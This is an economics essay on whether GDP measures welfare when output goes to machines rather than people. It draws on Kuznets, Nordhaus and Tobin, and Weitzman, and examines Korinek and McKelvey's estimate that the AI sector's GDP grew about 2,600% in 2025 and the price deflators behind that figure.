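Hornbeck and Logan estimate that these gains were equivalent to 7 to 60 years of technological progress at the pace of the time. They conclude that slavery was inefficient as well as wrong, because it cost enslaved people far more than it earned their owners.

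The main objection concerns the value of a statistical life, which measures how free people trade money against small risks of death. It is far from clear that this can be used to value a lifetime of slavery. Hornbeck and Logan accept that it could be too high or too low, but reply that many enslaved people risked death to escape, so a cost on this scale is not absurd. The result also depends heavily on how many years' pay a life is assumed to be worth. Typical estimates run from 100 to 200 years' pay, and the same arithmetic would then put the gain between 21% and 48% of GDP.

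The evidence that there was any gain at all is firmer. Freed people mostly turned down gang work at 2.5 times normal pay, and the gain would disappear only if 1.5 times normal pay had been enough to compensate them for everything slavery involved.

Emancipation greatly improved the lives of 4 million people, but GDP recorded none of this gain, and the output statistics show a loss. Farm output in the former slave states fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880, which Ransom and Sutch attribute mainly to freed people choosing to work less rather than to war damage. Black women cut their hours by 40 to 55% and men by 15 to 20%. Some of the women's time went into caring for their own homes and children, which GDP doesn't count.

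### Who counts, and the comparison with AI

Gallman's figures and Sutch's both rest on a judgement about who counts. Gallman's seem more neutral because they follow the usual rules, which count every resident's consumption, whatever the person's legal status. Counting everyone is a good reason, moral as well as technical, to prefer his figures as a measure of how well the economy served its people.

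Historians have made similar judgements about what else to count. Kuznets left much of government output out of GNP, arguing that people want services such as keeping order only as a means to other things. Gallman followed him. Nancy Folbre and Barnet Wagman objected that GNP leaves out women's unpaid work at home, and produced estimates that include it. Growth in their estimates followed almost the same trend as growth in GNP, but only because they assumed that productivity rose as fast in homes as in the market.

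The comparison with AI fails on the most important point, because enslaved people were human beings who certainly had interests, and it is uncertain whether AI systems have any. Nobody needed a theory of consciousness to recognise the interests of enslaved people. They ran away despite terrible punishments, and after emancipation they searched for relatives whom owners had sold. The law and their owners denied these interests, and treating an enslaved person's food as fuel ignored them too. Treating a data centre's electricity as an input may simply be accurate.

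Hornbeck and Logan similarly distinguish people from equipment. They note that for ordinary capital, there is generally no need to consider costs beyond those the owner already bears, such as wear. The same is true of AI systems if they have no welfare. If some do, counting their electricity as consumption would still not measure their welfare, just as Gallman's figures include enslaved people's food but not the harm slavery did to them.

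## Should output count as growth if it does little for people?

Simon Kuznets, who directed the first official US estimates of national income in the 1930s, thought statisticians couldn't decide what to count as final output without deciding what an economy is for. He believed it exists to satisfy people's wants. On that view, a machine that will never do anything for a person isn't final output, however long it lasts.

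### Kuznets on war output

The Second World War turned this into a practical problem, because the United States was producing huge quantities of things that nobody could consume. Kuznets had favoured estimates that would subtract all spending on armaments, in a 1937 passage quoted in *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*. By the end of the war he was more flexible. In *Treatment of War Output*, Kuznets (1945) wrote that peacetime estimates assume "production is for man, not man for production", and that the rules for net product follow from this. Statisticians count bread in full because feeding people is the aim, but they count only net additions to the stock of ovens, because only those can increase the later supply of bread.

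Statisticians can treat a tank as capital, like an oven, if it protects a country's future production, but then they also have to write it off. Kuznets assumed that the United States would make and use up $349 billion of war goods, at 1939 prices, over a 30-year "war cycle" from 1939 to 1968, or about $11.6 billion a year. In 1943 it made $50.2 billion of war goods, so the net addition was $38.6 billion. He assumed that it would make only $6 billion in each year of peace, a net loss of $5.6 billion. Under these assumptions, war production adds nothing to net product over the whole cycle.

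He also tried writing off each type of war good over its own working life. By this method, war production accounts for $23 billion of the $349 billion over the 30 years, but the two methods give very different growth rates during the war. The figures below are in billions of dollars and include wartime inflation.

| | 1939 | 1943 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods for consumers | 64.8 | 94.1 | 45% |
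| Net product without war output | 70.8 | 87.6 | 24% |
| Net product, war goods written off by type | 71.7 | 133.3 | 86% |
| Net product, war goods written off evenly | 60.6 | 150.1 | 148% |

To avoid the choice, Kuznets considered valuing war output by the steel and labour used to make it, which everyone agrees are valuable because they could have gone into cars. He rejected this because steel has value only through the products that people expect to make from it. Counting it in full when it goes into tanks tacitly assumes that the tanks are worth as much as the cars. One could make the same objection to counting every chip in a machine economy just because it could have run a service for people.

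Kuznets's criterion is less closely tied to human purposes than his slogan suggests. He defined an economy's purposes as the results that its "operative controls" intend and approve, whether a government or long-standing custom sets those purposes. He calculated a version of US net product that treated providing war goods as the economy's only purpose. On that assumption, workers' food is presumably an input to war production, like fuel. If AI systems controlled an economy and ran it to build more machines, bread would be an input by the same reasoning. Anyone who relies on Kuznets to exclude machine output therefore has to add that human purposes are the ones that matter, whoever is in control.

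### The Commerce Department's reply

The Commerce Department, which had published Kuznets's first estimates, wanted a measure for planning the war. Kane's *Measures and Motivations* (2012) describes the problem facing Milton Gilbert, who led the department's work in the 1940s. The White House planned to spend $56 billion on defence in 1943. Many analysts subtracted this from a national income of about $110 billion, which left $54 billion for everything else, a third less than in 1941.

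Gilbert thought this was too gloomy. National income left out business taxes, which the government could spend on the war, and the cost of replacing worn-out machines, which companies could put off. Using GNP, which includes both, the department estimated that only about 10% of the war output would have to come from cuts to everyday consumption and other government services. Another 48% would come from cuts to private investment and durable consumer goods. The rest would come from more workers, longer hours and higher productivity.

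In 1948 Kuznets reviewed the department's new national accounts and attacked them for counting everything the government bought as final output, because government spending would then raise measured growth whether or not anyone benefited. The blog post *Intermediate Goods and Duplication* quotes both sides of the exchange. Kuznets wanted to measure "the end-result of activity – not of the volume of activity itself", and he called it "fetishism" to treat the government as the ultimate consumer. He would presumably have objected to treating an AI-run firm that way too.

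Gilbert and three colleagues, George Jaszi, Edward Denison and Charles Schwartz, replied that nobody could examine every purchase to find out what it was for. "Any measure of total production must be somewhat conventional," they wrote. Kane explains that their own convention was to classify purchases by type of buyer, counting everything individuals and governments bought as final. They conceded that different institutions could put similar things in different categories. They also thought Kuznets's method would force statisticians to make bold assumptions about how social and political conditions changed over time.

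The department won, and statisticians still rely mainly on the type of buyer, so it matters who pays for a calculation of pi. Jaszi later listed helping to bring Kuznets's definition "down to earth" among his main contributions.

The department's reply is convincing for services such as policing, which protects shops and homes at once. It is less convincing for a machine economy, in which a whole sector might serve nobody. Statisticians could accept some unclear cases if most output were clearly useful or clearly useless.

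### Regrettable necessities

In *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972), the economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin tried to do what the department had called impractical. They constructed an experimental "measure of economic welfare" for the United States, which excluded spending on what they called regrettable necessities, such as commuting, police, road maintenance and defence. They thought people wanted these things only for the sake of something else, though they didn't consider the spending wasted. Defence spending had risen from $0.5 billion in 1929 to $50 billion in 1965, and they thought it obvious that the value of the country's security had not risen a hundredfold.

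They also added things that GNP leaves out. The table gives their figures in billions of dollars at 1958 prices.

| | 1929 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross national product | 203.6 | 617.8 |
| Wear on capital | −20.0 | −54.7 |
| Regrettable and intermediate spending | −17.0 | −94.1 |
| Leisure | +339.5 | +626.9 |
| Unpaid work | +85.7 | +295.4 |
| Drawbacks of city life | −12.5 | −34.6 |
| Further adjustments for capital | −35.7 | −115.6 |
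| **Measure of economic welfare** | **543.6** | **1,241.1** |

"Is Growth Obsolete?" by William Nordhaus and James Tobin reports that regrettable spending rose from 8% of GNP to 16%, although its table gives about 15% for 1965. Their measure of economic welfare grew by 1.1% a year per person, compared with 1.7% for net national product. Nordhaus and Tobin concluded that the progress in the official figures was not a myth.

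The slower growth comes mainly from how they valued leisure. Leisure makes up more than half of their measure, and by their preferred method its value per person grew by only about 0.4% a year. Without leisure, their measure grew by about 1.8% a year, roughly as fast as net national product. When they assumed instead that technical progress had raised the value of an hour of leisure as much as that of an hour of work, their full measure grew by about 2.3% a year. Removing regrettable spending on its own lowered growth by only about 0.2 percentage points.

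Nordhaus and Tobin admitted that it was hard to decide which spending counted as regrettable. People eat partly so they can work, and other people's tastes and companies' advertising shape what they want. They remarked that perhaps all wants are regrettable necessities, in which case the net welfare from production is zero by definition.

Their adjustments wouldn't remove machines from the measured output of a machine economy. They subtracted the investment needed to keep consumption per person growing at its usual rate, and counted any investment beyond that as extra provision for future consumers. Kuznets counted additions to the stock of ovens for much the same reason. All three economists assumed that investment eventually leads to consumption.

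### Weitzman's theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when that assumption justifies adding investment to consumption. In *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy* (Weitzman, 1976), he proved that if an economy is on an optimal path and some other conditions hold, its net product equals the constant level of consumption that would be worth as much as all the consumption the economy will go on to provide.

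Suppose an economy has a net product of 100. People consume 80 and invest 20 at a return of 5% a year, which adds 1 to net product in every later year. If they invest nothing more, they consume 80 in the first year and 101 a year from then on. At 5% interest, receiving an extra 1 a year forever is worth 20 today, which makes up for the 20 they didn't consume in the first year. Their consumption is therefore worth as much as consuming 100 every year, and 100 is the net product that statisticians recorded in the first year.

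In general,

C(t) + p(t) × I(t) = r × ∫ e^(−r(s − t)) × C(s) ds

where the integral runs from the present, t, to infinity. The left side is net product, made up of consumption C plus net investment I valued at p, the price of a new machine in units of consumption. The right side adds up all future consumption, discounted at the rate of return r, and turns the total into a constant yearly amount.

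Mukoyama (2021), in *Weitzman (1976)*, gives a short derivation. Net investment earns the return r, so net product Y grows by

dY/dt = r × p × I = r × (Y − C)

The solution of this equation is the formula above plus the present value of net product in the infinitely distant future. The theorem requires this second term to be zero.

It also needs other assumptions. In *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable*, Weitzman and Löfgren (1997) assume a single consumption good, a constant rate of return, and competitive markets in which people correctly foresee future prices. Net investment has to cover every kind of capital, including skills and natural resources. The condition they consider by far the most restrictive is that technology doesn't improve on its own.

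If it does improve, net product understates the consumption to come. Let n be the yearly rate at which technology makes labour more productive, and k the ratio of capital to net product. The understatement, as a share of net product, is

n × (1 − r × k) ÷ (r − n)

With n at 1.5%, r at 4% and k at 8, roughly their estimates for the United States, this comes to 41%. With n at 3%, it would be 204%, although a real economy's rate of return would probably rise too. Rapid progress in AI could therefore make net product greatly understate future consumption, provided that people eventually benefit.

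### Investment that never becomes consumption

Now suppose that the owners in the example never stop investing. People go on consuming 80 a year, and everything else goes into machines.

| Year | Net product | Consumption | Net investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 101 | 80 | 21 |
| 3 | 102.05 | 80 | 22.05 |
| 50 | 298.4 | 80 | 218.4 |

Net product triples in 50 years, but people's consumption is worth 80 a year forever. The other 20 of the first year's net product is the leftover term. Net investment grows by 5% a year, so discounting it at 5% gives 20 for every future year. The accounts record that 20 for machines that will never provide any consumption.

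Weitzman and Löfgren exclude such a path by requiring the discounted value of all capital to eventually shrink towards zero. If it doesn't, people are accumulating wealth that nobody will ever use, and they would be better off consuming some of it. An owner who enjoys accumulating machines for its own sake might not be better off, but only consumption counts in the theorem.

The theorem also covers machines that can only make more machines. An extra one would never add to consumption, so its correct price in units of consumption is zero. With p at zero, net investment adds nothing to the left side of the formula, and net product is 80 in every year of the table. A statistician using market prices would still record net product as 100 in the first year, because AI-run firms would still be paying for the machines.

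The gap is much larger for the economy of 100 machines, whose GDP grew by at least 70% a year. Its net product in the first year was 80, and its return on investment was 80% a year. If human consumption starts at 10 and grows by 2% a year forever, then at that return it is worth only as much as a constant 10.3 a year. Nearly 70 of the 80 therefore corresponds to no human consumption.

### The case for counting it anyway

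People who use GDP for something other than welfare can accept all this and still want to count the machines' output. The United Nations uses unpaid housework to show why accounts shouldn't simply follow well-being. If statisticians counted housework as production, nearly every adult would be economically active and unemployment would disappear from the statistics. The draft instead encourages countries to publish extended accounts that include housework, alongside the main ones. For a machine economy, they could likewise publish GDP under the present rules next to a measure of what people receive.

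GDP also includes a lot of output that does little or nothing for people. US war output in 1943 was $81 billion, not far below the $94 billion of goods for consumers, and the Commerce Department counted all of it. War output is an imperfect precedent for counting output made for AI systems, since Americans wanted to win the war. Nordhaus and Tobin also allowed that people might be better off with defence spending than without it.

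Competition can make even peacetime spending useless. An opinion article in the Gulf Times describes rival law firms that both use AI to search every possible precedent, so neither gains an advantage. The article concludes that such contests raise neither GDP nor welfare. That is right about GDP when the clients are companies, because their legal costs are intermediate inputs, which GDP excludes. But if two divorcing spouses each spend $10,000 on lawyers whose efforts cancel out, GDP includes the full $20,000.

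The article also describes the reverse case, in which a wonder drug gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health but adds almost nothing to GDP because automated factories make it with very cheap power. GDP growth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for people to be better off, even without a machine economy.

But this argument depends on how much output is useless. Regrettable spending took up about a sixth of US output in 1965, and GNP could still give a fair idea of whether Americans were getting richer. In the economy of 100 machines, output other than human consumption reaches 98% of GDP by the fourth year. A statistic compiled by the same rules can be a good rough guide to living standards in the first case and useless in the second.

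### AI products that leave people worse off

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) tries to quantify the effect of AI products that raise GDP but lower welfare. He starts from an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, who asked college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month. The students wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, or $53 on average. But the same students would pay $28 and $10, or $19 on average, for everyone they knew to leave the platforms, themselves included.

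Both answers can be sincere. A student whose friends are all on Instagram would lose touch with them by leaving alone, yet would rather that nobody used it. If a platform could charge each user the full $53, it would do $19 of harm per user, or 36 cents for each dollar of revenue.

Acemoglu applies this ratio to revenue from products that he thinks might be comparable. Social media and digital advertising companies took in $460 billion, or 1.64% of US GDP. He adds 0.28% for computer security and assumes that attackers spend at least a third as much, which brings the total to about 2%. The harm is then

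0.02 × 0.36 = 0.0072

or 0.72% of GDP. The published paper gives it as 0.072%, which is a slip in the arithmetic. The correct figure is large next to his main estimates of what AI will add to US GDP over ten years, which range from 0.93% to 1.16%. Those estimates leave out both good and bad new tasks.

The 2% is probably too high. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns two thirds of the $460 billion, and Acemoglu himself notes that much of Google's search revenue may have nothing to do with manipulation. Most of this revenue also comes from advertisers, so new revenue worth 2% of GDP would raise GDP by less than 2%, and perhaps not at all, as with the advertising that pays for free chatbots.

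Critics objected more to the comparison with social media. A Marginal Revolution blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), pointed out that the paper has no empirical argument that most new AI products would be harmful. It gave the example of Midjourney, an image generator that people seem to use because it is fun, not because their friends have trapped them into using it. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a LessWrong post, made a similar complaint and added that the paper quantified the effect of bad new tasks but ignored the gains from good ones.

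These objections are fair about the size of the effect, and Acemoglu called the exercise extremely preliminary. Still, it is hard to deny that some AI products will work like this, and they are a problem for the human standard too. The United Nations draft presumes that services improve things for the people who ask for them, and a measure that counted only human consumption would presume the same. It would exclude machines that build machines but include a manipulative app that people paid for.

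### A society with nobody there to benefit

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a society far more advanced than ours that contains no one who is conscious or whose welfare matters. It would be full of economic miracles, but he compares it to "a Disneyland with no children". *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online discussion of the book, summarises how this might happen. Artificial minds would compete for wages, and if consciousness didn't help them earn more, minds without it could take over.

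GDP might not fall in such a society. If the companies survived as legal entities and machines compiled the statistics under the present rules, the statistics could still show investment and growth. Human consumption would be zero, which would make the right side of Weitzman's formula zero, so the correct price of every machine would also be zero. This is the clearest case of recorded output growing without benefiting anyone, and it doesn't depend on a disputed judgment about which spending is regrettable.

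The assessment changes if AI systems have welfare, although the evidence about that is very uncertain. Some of what they use could then be consumption in the theorem's sense. Suppose people in the earlier example consume 80 and AI systems use the other 20 each year in ways that improve their lives. Total consumption is then 100, equal to net product. Growth in the AI systems' consumption would be a real gain for them, even if people never received any of it.

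Output would still be a poor measure of that gain. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which Bostrom wrote with Carl Shulman, raises the possibility that mass-produced digital minds could benefit enormously from small amounts of resources. GDP would count a dollar of computing as a dollar whether it did as much for one of these minds as a thousand dollars of spending does for a person or made that mind miserable.

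Whether having more AI systems would be an improvement depends on whether average or total welfare matters. Nordhaus and Tobin measured welfare per person because they thought few people regard it as a gain when a population grows and its average standard of living stays the same. By that standard, doubling the number of identical, equally contented AI systems would add nothing, though someone who cares about total welfare would count it as a large improvement.

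Bostrom and Shulman warn that failing to respect the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. Growth that was good for AI systems might use land and energy that people need. The economist Robin Hanson worries instead that people will reject a future society too quickly because it is strange. According to *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who dislike a world of emulations (software copies of human minds) to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values. His comparison has some force if the successors can enjoy their lives, but none if they aren't conscious.

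### If people own the machines but haven't consumed the proceeds

Machine output may also do little for people because they are putting off consumption. Suppose the owners of the 100 machines stop adding to them in the fourth year and from then on consume the whole net product, about 418 units a year.

| What the owners do | Recorded net product in year 1 | Constant consumption of equal value |
|---|---|---|
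| Start consuming in year 4 | 80 | 80 |
| Start consuming in year 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Never do so | 80 | 10.3 |

If they start consuming in year four, their consumption is worth the same as 80 a year forever, which is the net product statisticians initially recorded. The same is true if they wait until year ten, because the 80% return compensates them for the delay. So the recorded 80 may be fully justified or may correspond to little benefit for people, and nobody can tell which from the accounts for the first three years.

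This is a good reason to count the machines while people own them and can choose what they make. Retirement savings make a person better off even before they are spent, so an economist who left them out would understate how well that person was doing. Likewise, the growth isn't necessarily useless just because human consumption has barely grown for a few years.

The argument gets weaker as the wait gets longer. An owner who dies in year nine gets nothing from consumption that begins in year ten, even if the heirs do. The formula adds up everyone's consumption regardless of who gets it, so the result would still be 80 if one family owned all the machines and everyone else went hungry.

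It also matters whether the machines can eventually make what people want. Defenders of GDP sometimes reply that it at least measures the economy's capacity to meet needs if it were redirected. *Intermediate Goods and Duplication* answers that current output doesn't show how much redirecting it would cost. If chip factories and robot plants could turn only half of the 418 units into things people wanted, the consumption that begins in year four would be worth about 44 a year instead of 80. Investors who expected this would pay less for the machines, so recorded net product would be lower from the start. But if most buyers were AI-run firms that wanted the machines only to build more of them, the price might never fall.

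Even people who legally own an AI-run firm may not benefit from its output. Shareholders could own the firm for decades without being able to make it pay a dividend. Their shares would then be a claim on consumption they may never get, but statisticians would still record the firm's new machines at full price.

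## What does growth look like when the AI sector is given its own GDP?

*Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Korinek and McKelvey (2026), treats the US AI sector as a separate country. It estimates that the sector's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025 and grew by roughly 2,600% in real terms in a year. Most of the 2,600% depends on a single price index.

### An island of data centres

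Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all data centres and AI labs stand on one uninhabited island. The island imports electricity, chips and human labour from the mainland. It exports AI services and invests in new models. AI GDP is the value of the island's final products minus its imports.

In the law firm example, the firm bought an AI service for 60 and sold its advice to a household for 100. The AI service used electricity worth 10. Suppose that another 5 of the 60 paid staff at the data centre and the lab. The island then exports 60 and imports 15, so AI GDP is 45. The mainland's GDP is 55, made up of 10 from the power company, 5 from the staff and 40 from the law firm. The two add up to 100, which is ordinary GDP.

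AI GDP in dollars is therefore already part of ordinary GDP. It is hard to see there because the law firm uses up the service in producing its own, whereas for the island the same sale is an export, which counts as final output. AI GDP is also not the income of AI systems. People own the companies on the island, so the profits leave, and the island's GNP, which subtracts income paid abroad, would be close to zero.

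### From electricity to $250 billion

AI companies mostly don't report their AI business separately, so Korinek and McKelvey start from estimates of how much electricity US data centres use for AI. They use the power draw of each type of chip to convert that electricity into hours of chip time. They multiply those hours by the lowest contract rent for each type, and hold that rent constant over time. This gives $36.9 billion of compute in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025.

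Some of this compute trains models, and the rest runs finished models for users (inference). Hardly any data exist on the split, so Korinek and McKelvey assume it is equal. They also assume, based on AI companies' profit margins, that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the compute they use, and that labour for those services costs 10% as much as the compute.

| | 2025, $ billions |
|---|---|
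| Training compute (investment in models) | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Data centre labour | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

Under these assumptions, AI GDP is always 1.2 times spending on compute, minus about $12 billion for electricity and data centre staff. It grew by 145% in 2025 mainly because spending on compute grew by 142%. Changing the equal split would make little difference to the total, which would be about $229 billion if a quarter of the compute went to inference and $273 billion if three quarters did.

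As a check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimated compute from chip sales, and they consider the two methods broadly consistent. The chip-sales estimate covers the whole world and shows spending growing faster, by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025.

The method also counts free chatbots. In the ordinary accounts, a lab that gives its service away has negative value added. Korinek and McKelvey apply the 1.5 markup to all inference compute, whether or not anyone paid for the result. They see this as an advantage, since free services are useful to people. But it means the $164 billion includes some value that no company received as revenue.

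### How 145% becomes 2,600%

To convert spending into real growth, Korinek and McKelvey need a deflator for AI services. They use prices from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. The price data were collected for *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The deflator tracks the price per token (a word or part of a word) of the cheapest model that reaches each level of performance on benchmark tests.

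The price per token at a given level fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality. Models also gave longer answers, by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 leaves about 16, so the price of an answer of given quality fell by 94% a year. Spending on inference compute rose 2.42-fold in 2025, so the real output of AI services changed by a factor of

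2.42 × 15.9 ≈ 38.5

or growth of about 3,750%. For training, Korinek and McKelvey use the growth in physical computing capacity, which was 3.14-fold, and multiply it by an estimated 2.8-fold yearly improvement in training algorithms. That makes 788%. The average of the two growth rates is 2,271%, their figure for AI production in 2025.

Real AI GDP grew by 2,658%, faster than production, because the island's imports of electricity and labour grew more slowly than its output.

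If the price of AI services had not fallen, their output would have grown by 142% and AI production by 465%. So the deflator for AI services accounts for about 85% of the gap between growth in spending and growth in production.

The same deflator puts AI GDP in 2025 at $31.2 trillion in 2023 prices, which is more than the whole US economy produced that year. But nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. Korinek and McKelvey compare the island to a country whose exports grow quickly while their price collapses. The island sold nearly 39 times as much AI as the year before for 2.4 times as much money.

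The deflator may fall too fast, judging by their own figures for physical compute. If computing capacity roughly tripled and the output of AI services rose 38.5-fold, each unit of compute must have produced about 12 times as much output of the same quality. That is much more than the 2.8-fold improvement they assume for training. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models about three times more efficient each year. Companies have learned to make small models that match older, larger ones, which could explain part of the difference.

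Falling profit margins could explain some of the rest. If a provider halves its price by accepting less profit, the deflator halves but spending on compute stays the same, so the method wrongly records a doubling of output. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins were roughly stable, but acknowledge that they have little data on them.

### What if prices fell more slowly?

Other estimates of the price fall vary widely. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

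The slowest estimated price decline comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which found that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year. Zhu used 21,024 list prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how price varied with capability in each month. An index that tracks the price of each existing model, a method statistical agencies often use, fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. It misses most of the improvement because companies rarely cut the price of an old model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

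The table shows Korinek and McKelvey's calculation of AI production for 2025, redone with other deflators for AI services. Growth in training output is 788% in every case.

| Yearly fall in the price of AI services | Growth in AI services | Growth in AI production |
|---|---|---|
| 94% (Korinek and McKelvey) | 3,750% | 2,270% |
| 90% (Gundlach and colleagues, high) | 2,320% | 1,560% |
| 80% (Gundlach and colleagues, low) | 1,110% | 950% |
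| 40% (Zhu) | 300% | 550% |
| None | 140% | 470% |

Korinek and McKelvey write that growth would be extraordinary even if they had somewhat overstated the quality improvements. The table supports this claim, but most of the growth in the lower rows comes from training, and the deflator for training depends on a single estimate of progress in algorithms.

Zhu's 40% fall in price is also per token. If answers kept getting 2.2 times longer every year, the price of an answer would rise by about a third, and AI services would have grown by only 84%, less than spending on them. This is only a rough check, because it combines data from different periods. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen, mainly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. He cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the price of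 completing tasks by the cheapest method fell 13-fold each year.

The two deflators differ partly because they cover different models. Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model at each level. Zhu counts every model on sale equally, including many that few people use, and argues that a deflator has to cover the whole market. But he also weighted prices by the number of tokens sold for 56 models whose use on OpenRouter in 2025 he could observe, and by that measure the price at constant capability fell by about 95% a year. So Korinek and McKelvey's deflator may be roughly right for what OpenRouter's customers bought that year. It is much less certain to be right for the rest of the market, or for 2026, when Zhu's main index stopped falling.

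### Is a better benchmark score worth more?

All these deflators treat two models with the same benchmark performance as the same product, but buyers don't. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models, which any company may host, cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet their share of tokens sold never reached 30%. Most buyers were apparently paying for something that the benchmarks don't measure. A deflator that tracks the cheapest model at each performance level will often track one that most buyers didn't choose.

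Better scores also matter more for some uses than for others. Programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much weaker ones. The economics blog Conversable Economist similarly objects to the 2,000% figures because extra speed and power may be very valuable up to a point and worth little beyond it, so 2,000% more output need not be worth 2,000% more to users.

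On the other hand, the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed about the same while the price of any given level of performance fell sharply. Customers could have kept the same performance and saved most of the money, but many moved to better models instead. The improvements must have been worth a good deal to them, even if not as much as the deflator implies.

The benchmarks themselves are also a problem. Zhu examined nine of those that link older models to newer ones on his scale. Six worked differently for models released in different years, as one would expect if some models had been trained on the questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the yearly price fall in his main estimate from 40% to 29%. A deflator depends on how much better one model is than another, and benchmarks that rank models the same way can still give different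 sizes for the gaps between them.

Even improvements that users value may add little to ordinary GDP. Suppose the law firm's AI service becomes twice as good at the same price, and the firm's advice doesn't change. The island's real exports double, but the firm uses more input to make the same product, so combined GDP stays at 100.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound by assuming that all the improvement in AI services passes into final output. US real GDP growth would then have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

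A short calculation comes close to the 2025 figure. AI services were worth $67.8 billion in 2024, or about 0.2% of US GDP. A 38.5-fold rise in those services would add nearly 9% to GDP at 2024 prices, but about 0.5% at 2025 prices, because each unit was far cheaper by then. The index that US statisticians use averages growth at old and new prices, which gives a little over 4%. With Zhu's 40% fall in prices, the same calculation gives about 0.5%, and more than half of that comes from higher spending rather than better quality.

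The 4 points are a limit, and probably a distant one. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that mismeasured AI output is now large enough to change headline growth materially. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only small effects on overall US productivity so far, and note that most companies use AI lightly or not at all.

### Chips and models on the island

Chips are the largest spending item in the AI boom, but buying them has no direct effect on AI GDP. If the island installs $200 billion of chips, that amount is added as investment and subtracted as imports, just as US GDP adds and subtracts the racks that data centres buy from Mexico. Korinek and McKelvey count chips as imports because the human economy currently makes them. The chips add to AI GDP only later, through the compute they produce.

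This would change if AI-run factories on the island made the chips. If they used $50 billion of imported materials and labour to make the same $200 billion of chips, AI GDP would be $150 billion higher. At first this would only be a transfer, because the mainland would lose the chip factories and $150 billion of GDP. The island's figures alone would show a jump in growth, although the two economies together produced no more than before.

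After that, every increase in chip output would raise AI GDP, whatever the island used the chips for. An island that used all its chips to make more chips would grow very fast and export nothing. It would be like the economy of 100 machines, and people on the mainland would gain only what the island paid them for materials and labour, plus any profits it sent to its owners.

AI GDP is also a gross figure, so it doesn't deduct wear on the chips. The cost of buying them cancels out when they arrive on the island. At the rack costs and rents that Carpinelli and colleagues give, wear would equal 11 to 17% of the rent if a rack lasted four years. Applying that share to all $219 billion of compute in 2025 gives $24 billion to $37 billion of wear. The true share is probably higher, since Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest rents they could find.

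The treatment of models matters more. Korinek and McKelvey count all training compute as investment in "model capital". The ordinary rules don't allow this for a model that its owner retires within a year. If every model were that short-lived, AI GDP in 2025 would be

164.4 − 0.4 − 11.9 − 11.0 = 141.1

or $141 billion instead of $251 billion. Some of the training compute also goes into experiments, whose results can stay useful long after a particular model has gone, so the right figure is presumably somewhere in between.

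### A second set of accounts

Korinek and McKelvey intend AI GDP to "complement, not replace" ordinary GDP. They think ordinary GDP correctly shows that AI has so far improved people's economic welfare only modestly, while AI GDP shows how fast the AI sector's capacity is growing. The two measures might converge as AI spreads through the economy, but they might not if people don't share in the gains.

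They give a reason to expect that the gap won't last. Semiconductors and the internet also improved much faster than GDP suggested, but people had to use them, which limited how much these technologies could add to output. AI may replace human workers instead of helping them. Buyers would then compare its price with a worker's wage rather than with the price of last year's model, and the price might stop falling so quickly. Growth in AI capacity would begin to show up in ordinary GDP, perhaps suddenly. Governments that rely on taxing wages would want some warning. For that purpose, the figures for spending and physical compute may be more useful than the 2,600%, since they don't depend on benchmarks.

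Some readers took the growth figures more literally. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, headed its account with the claim that the US AI economy is growing at 2,000% a year, and compared mainstream economists and policymakers to the people in the film *Jaws* who haven't noticed the shark. (Korinek also works at Anthropic, though the newsletter says he did most of the research before he joined.) A reader replied that GDP already adds up consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, and asked what value AI adds that isn't in one of them. The reader is right about paid services measured in dollars, but the objection doesn't address free services or quality improvements that the official deflators miss.

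A review of the paper, *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, takes a position between these two. It recommends reading the 2,000 to 2,600% figure as a signal about productive capacity, not as growth in GDP or welfare, and publishing such figures with bands showing how much they depend on the assumptions. The bands would have to be very wide because the deflators differ so much.

Statistical agencies are considering a more modest approach called a satellite account, which picks out one kind of activity from all the industries it is spread across, using the same rules and data as the main accounts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has one for the digital economy, which made up 10% of US GDP in 2022. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), a paper by bureau staff, describes how the bureau could build one for AI. It would decide which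 products count as AI, estimate what share of each broader product category they make up, and then trace the industries that produce them.

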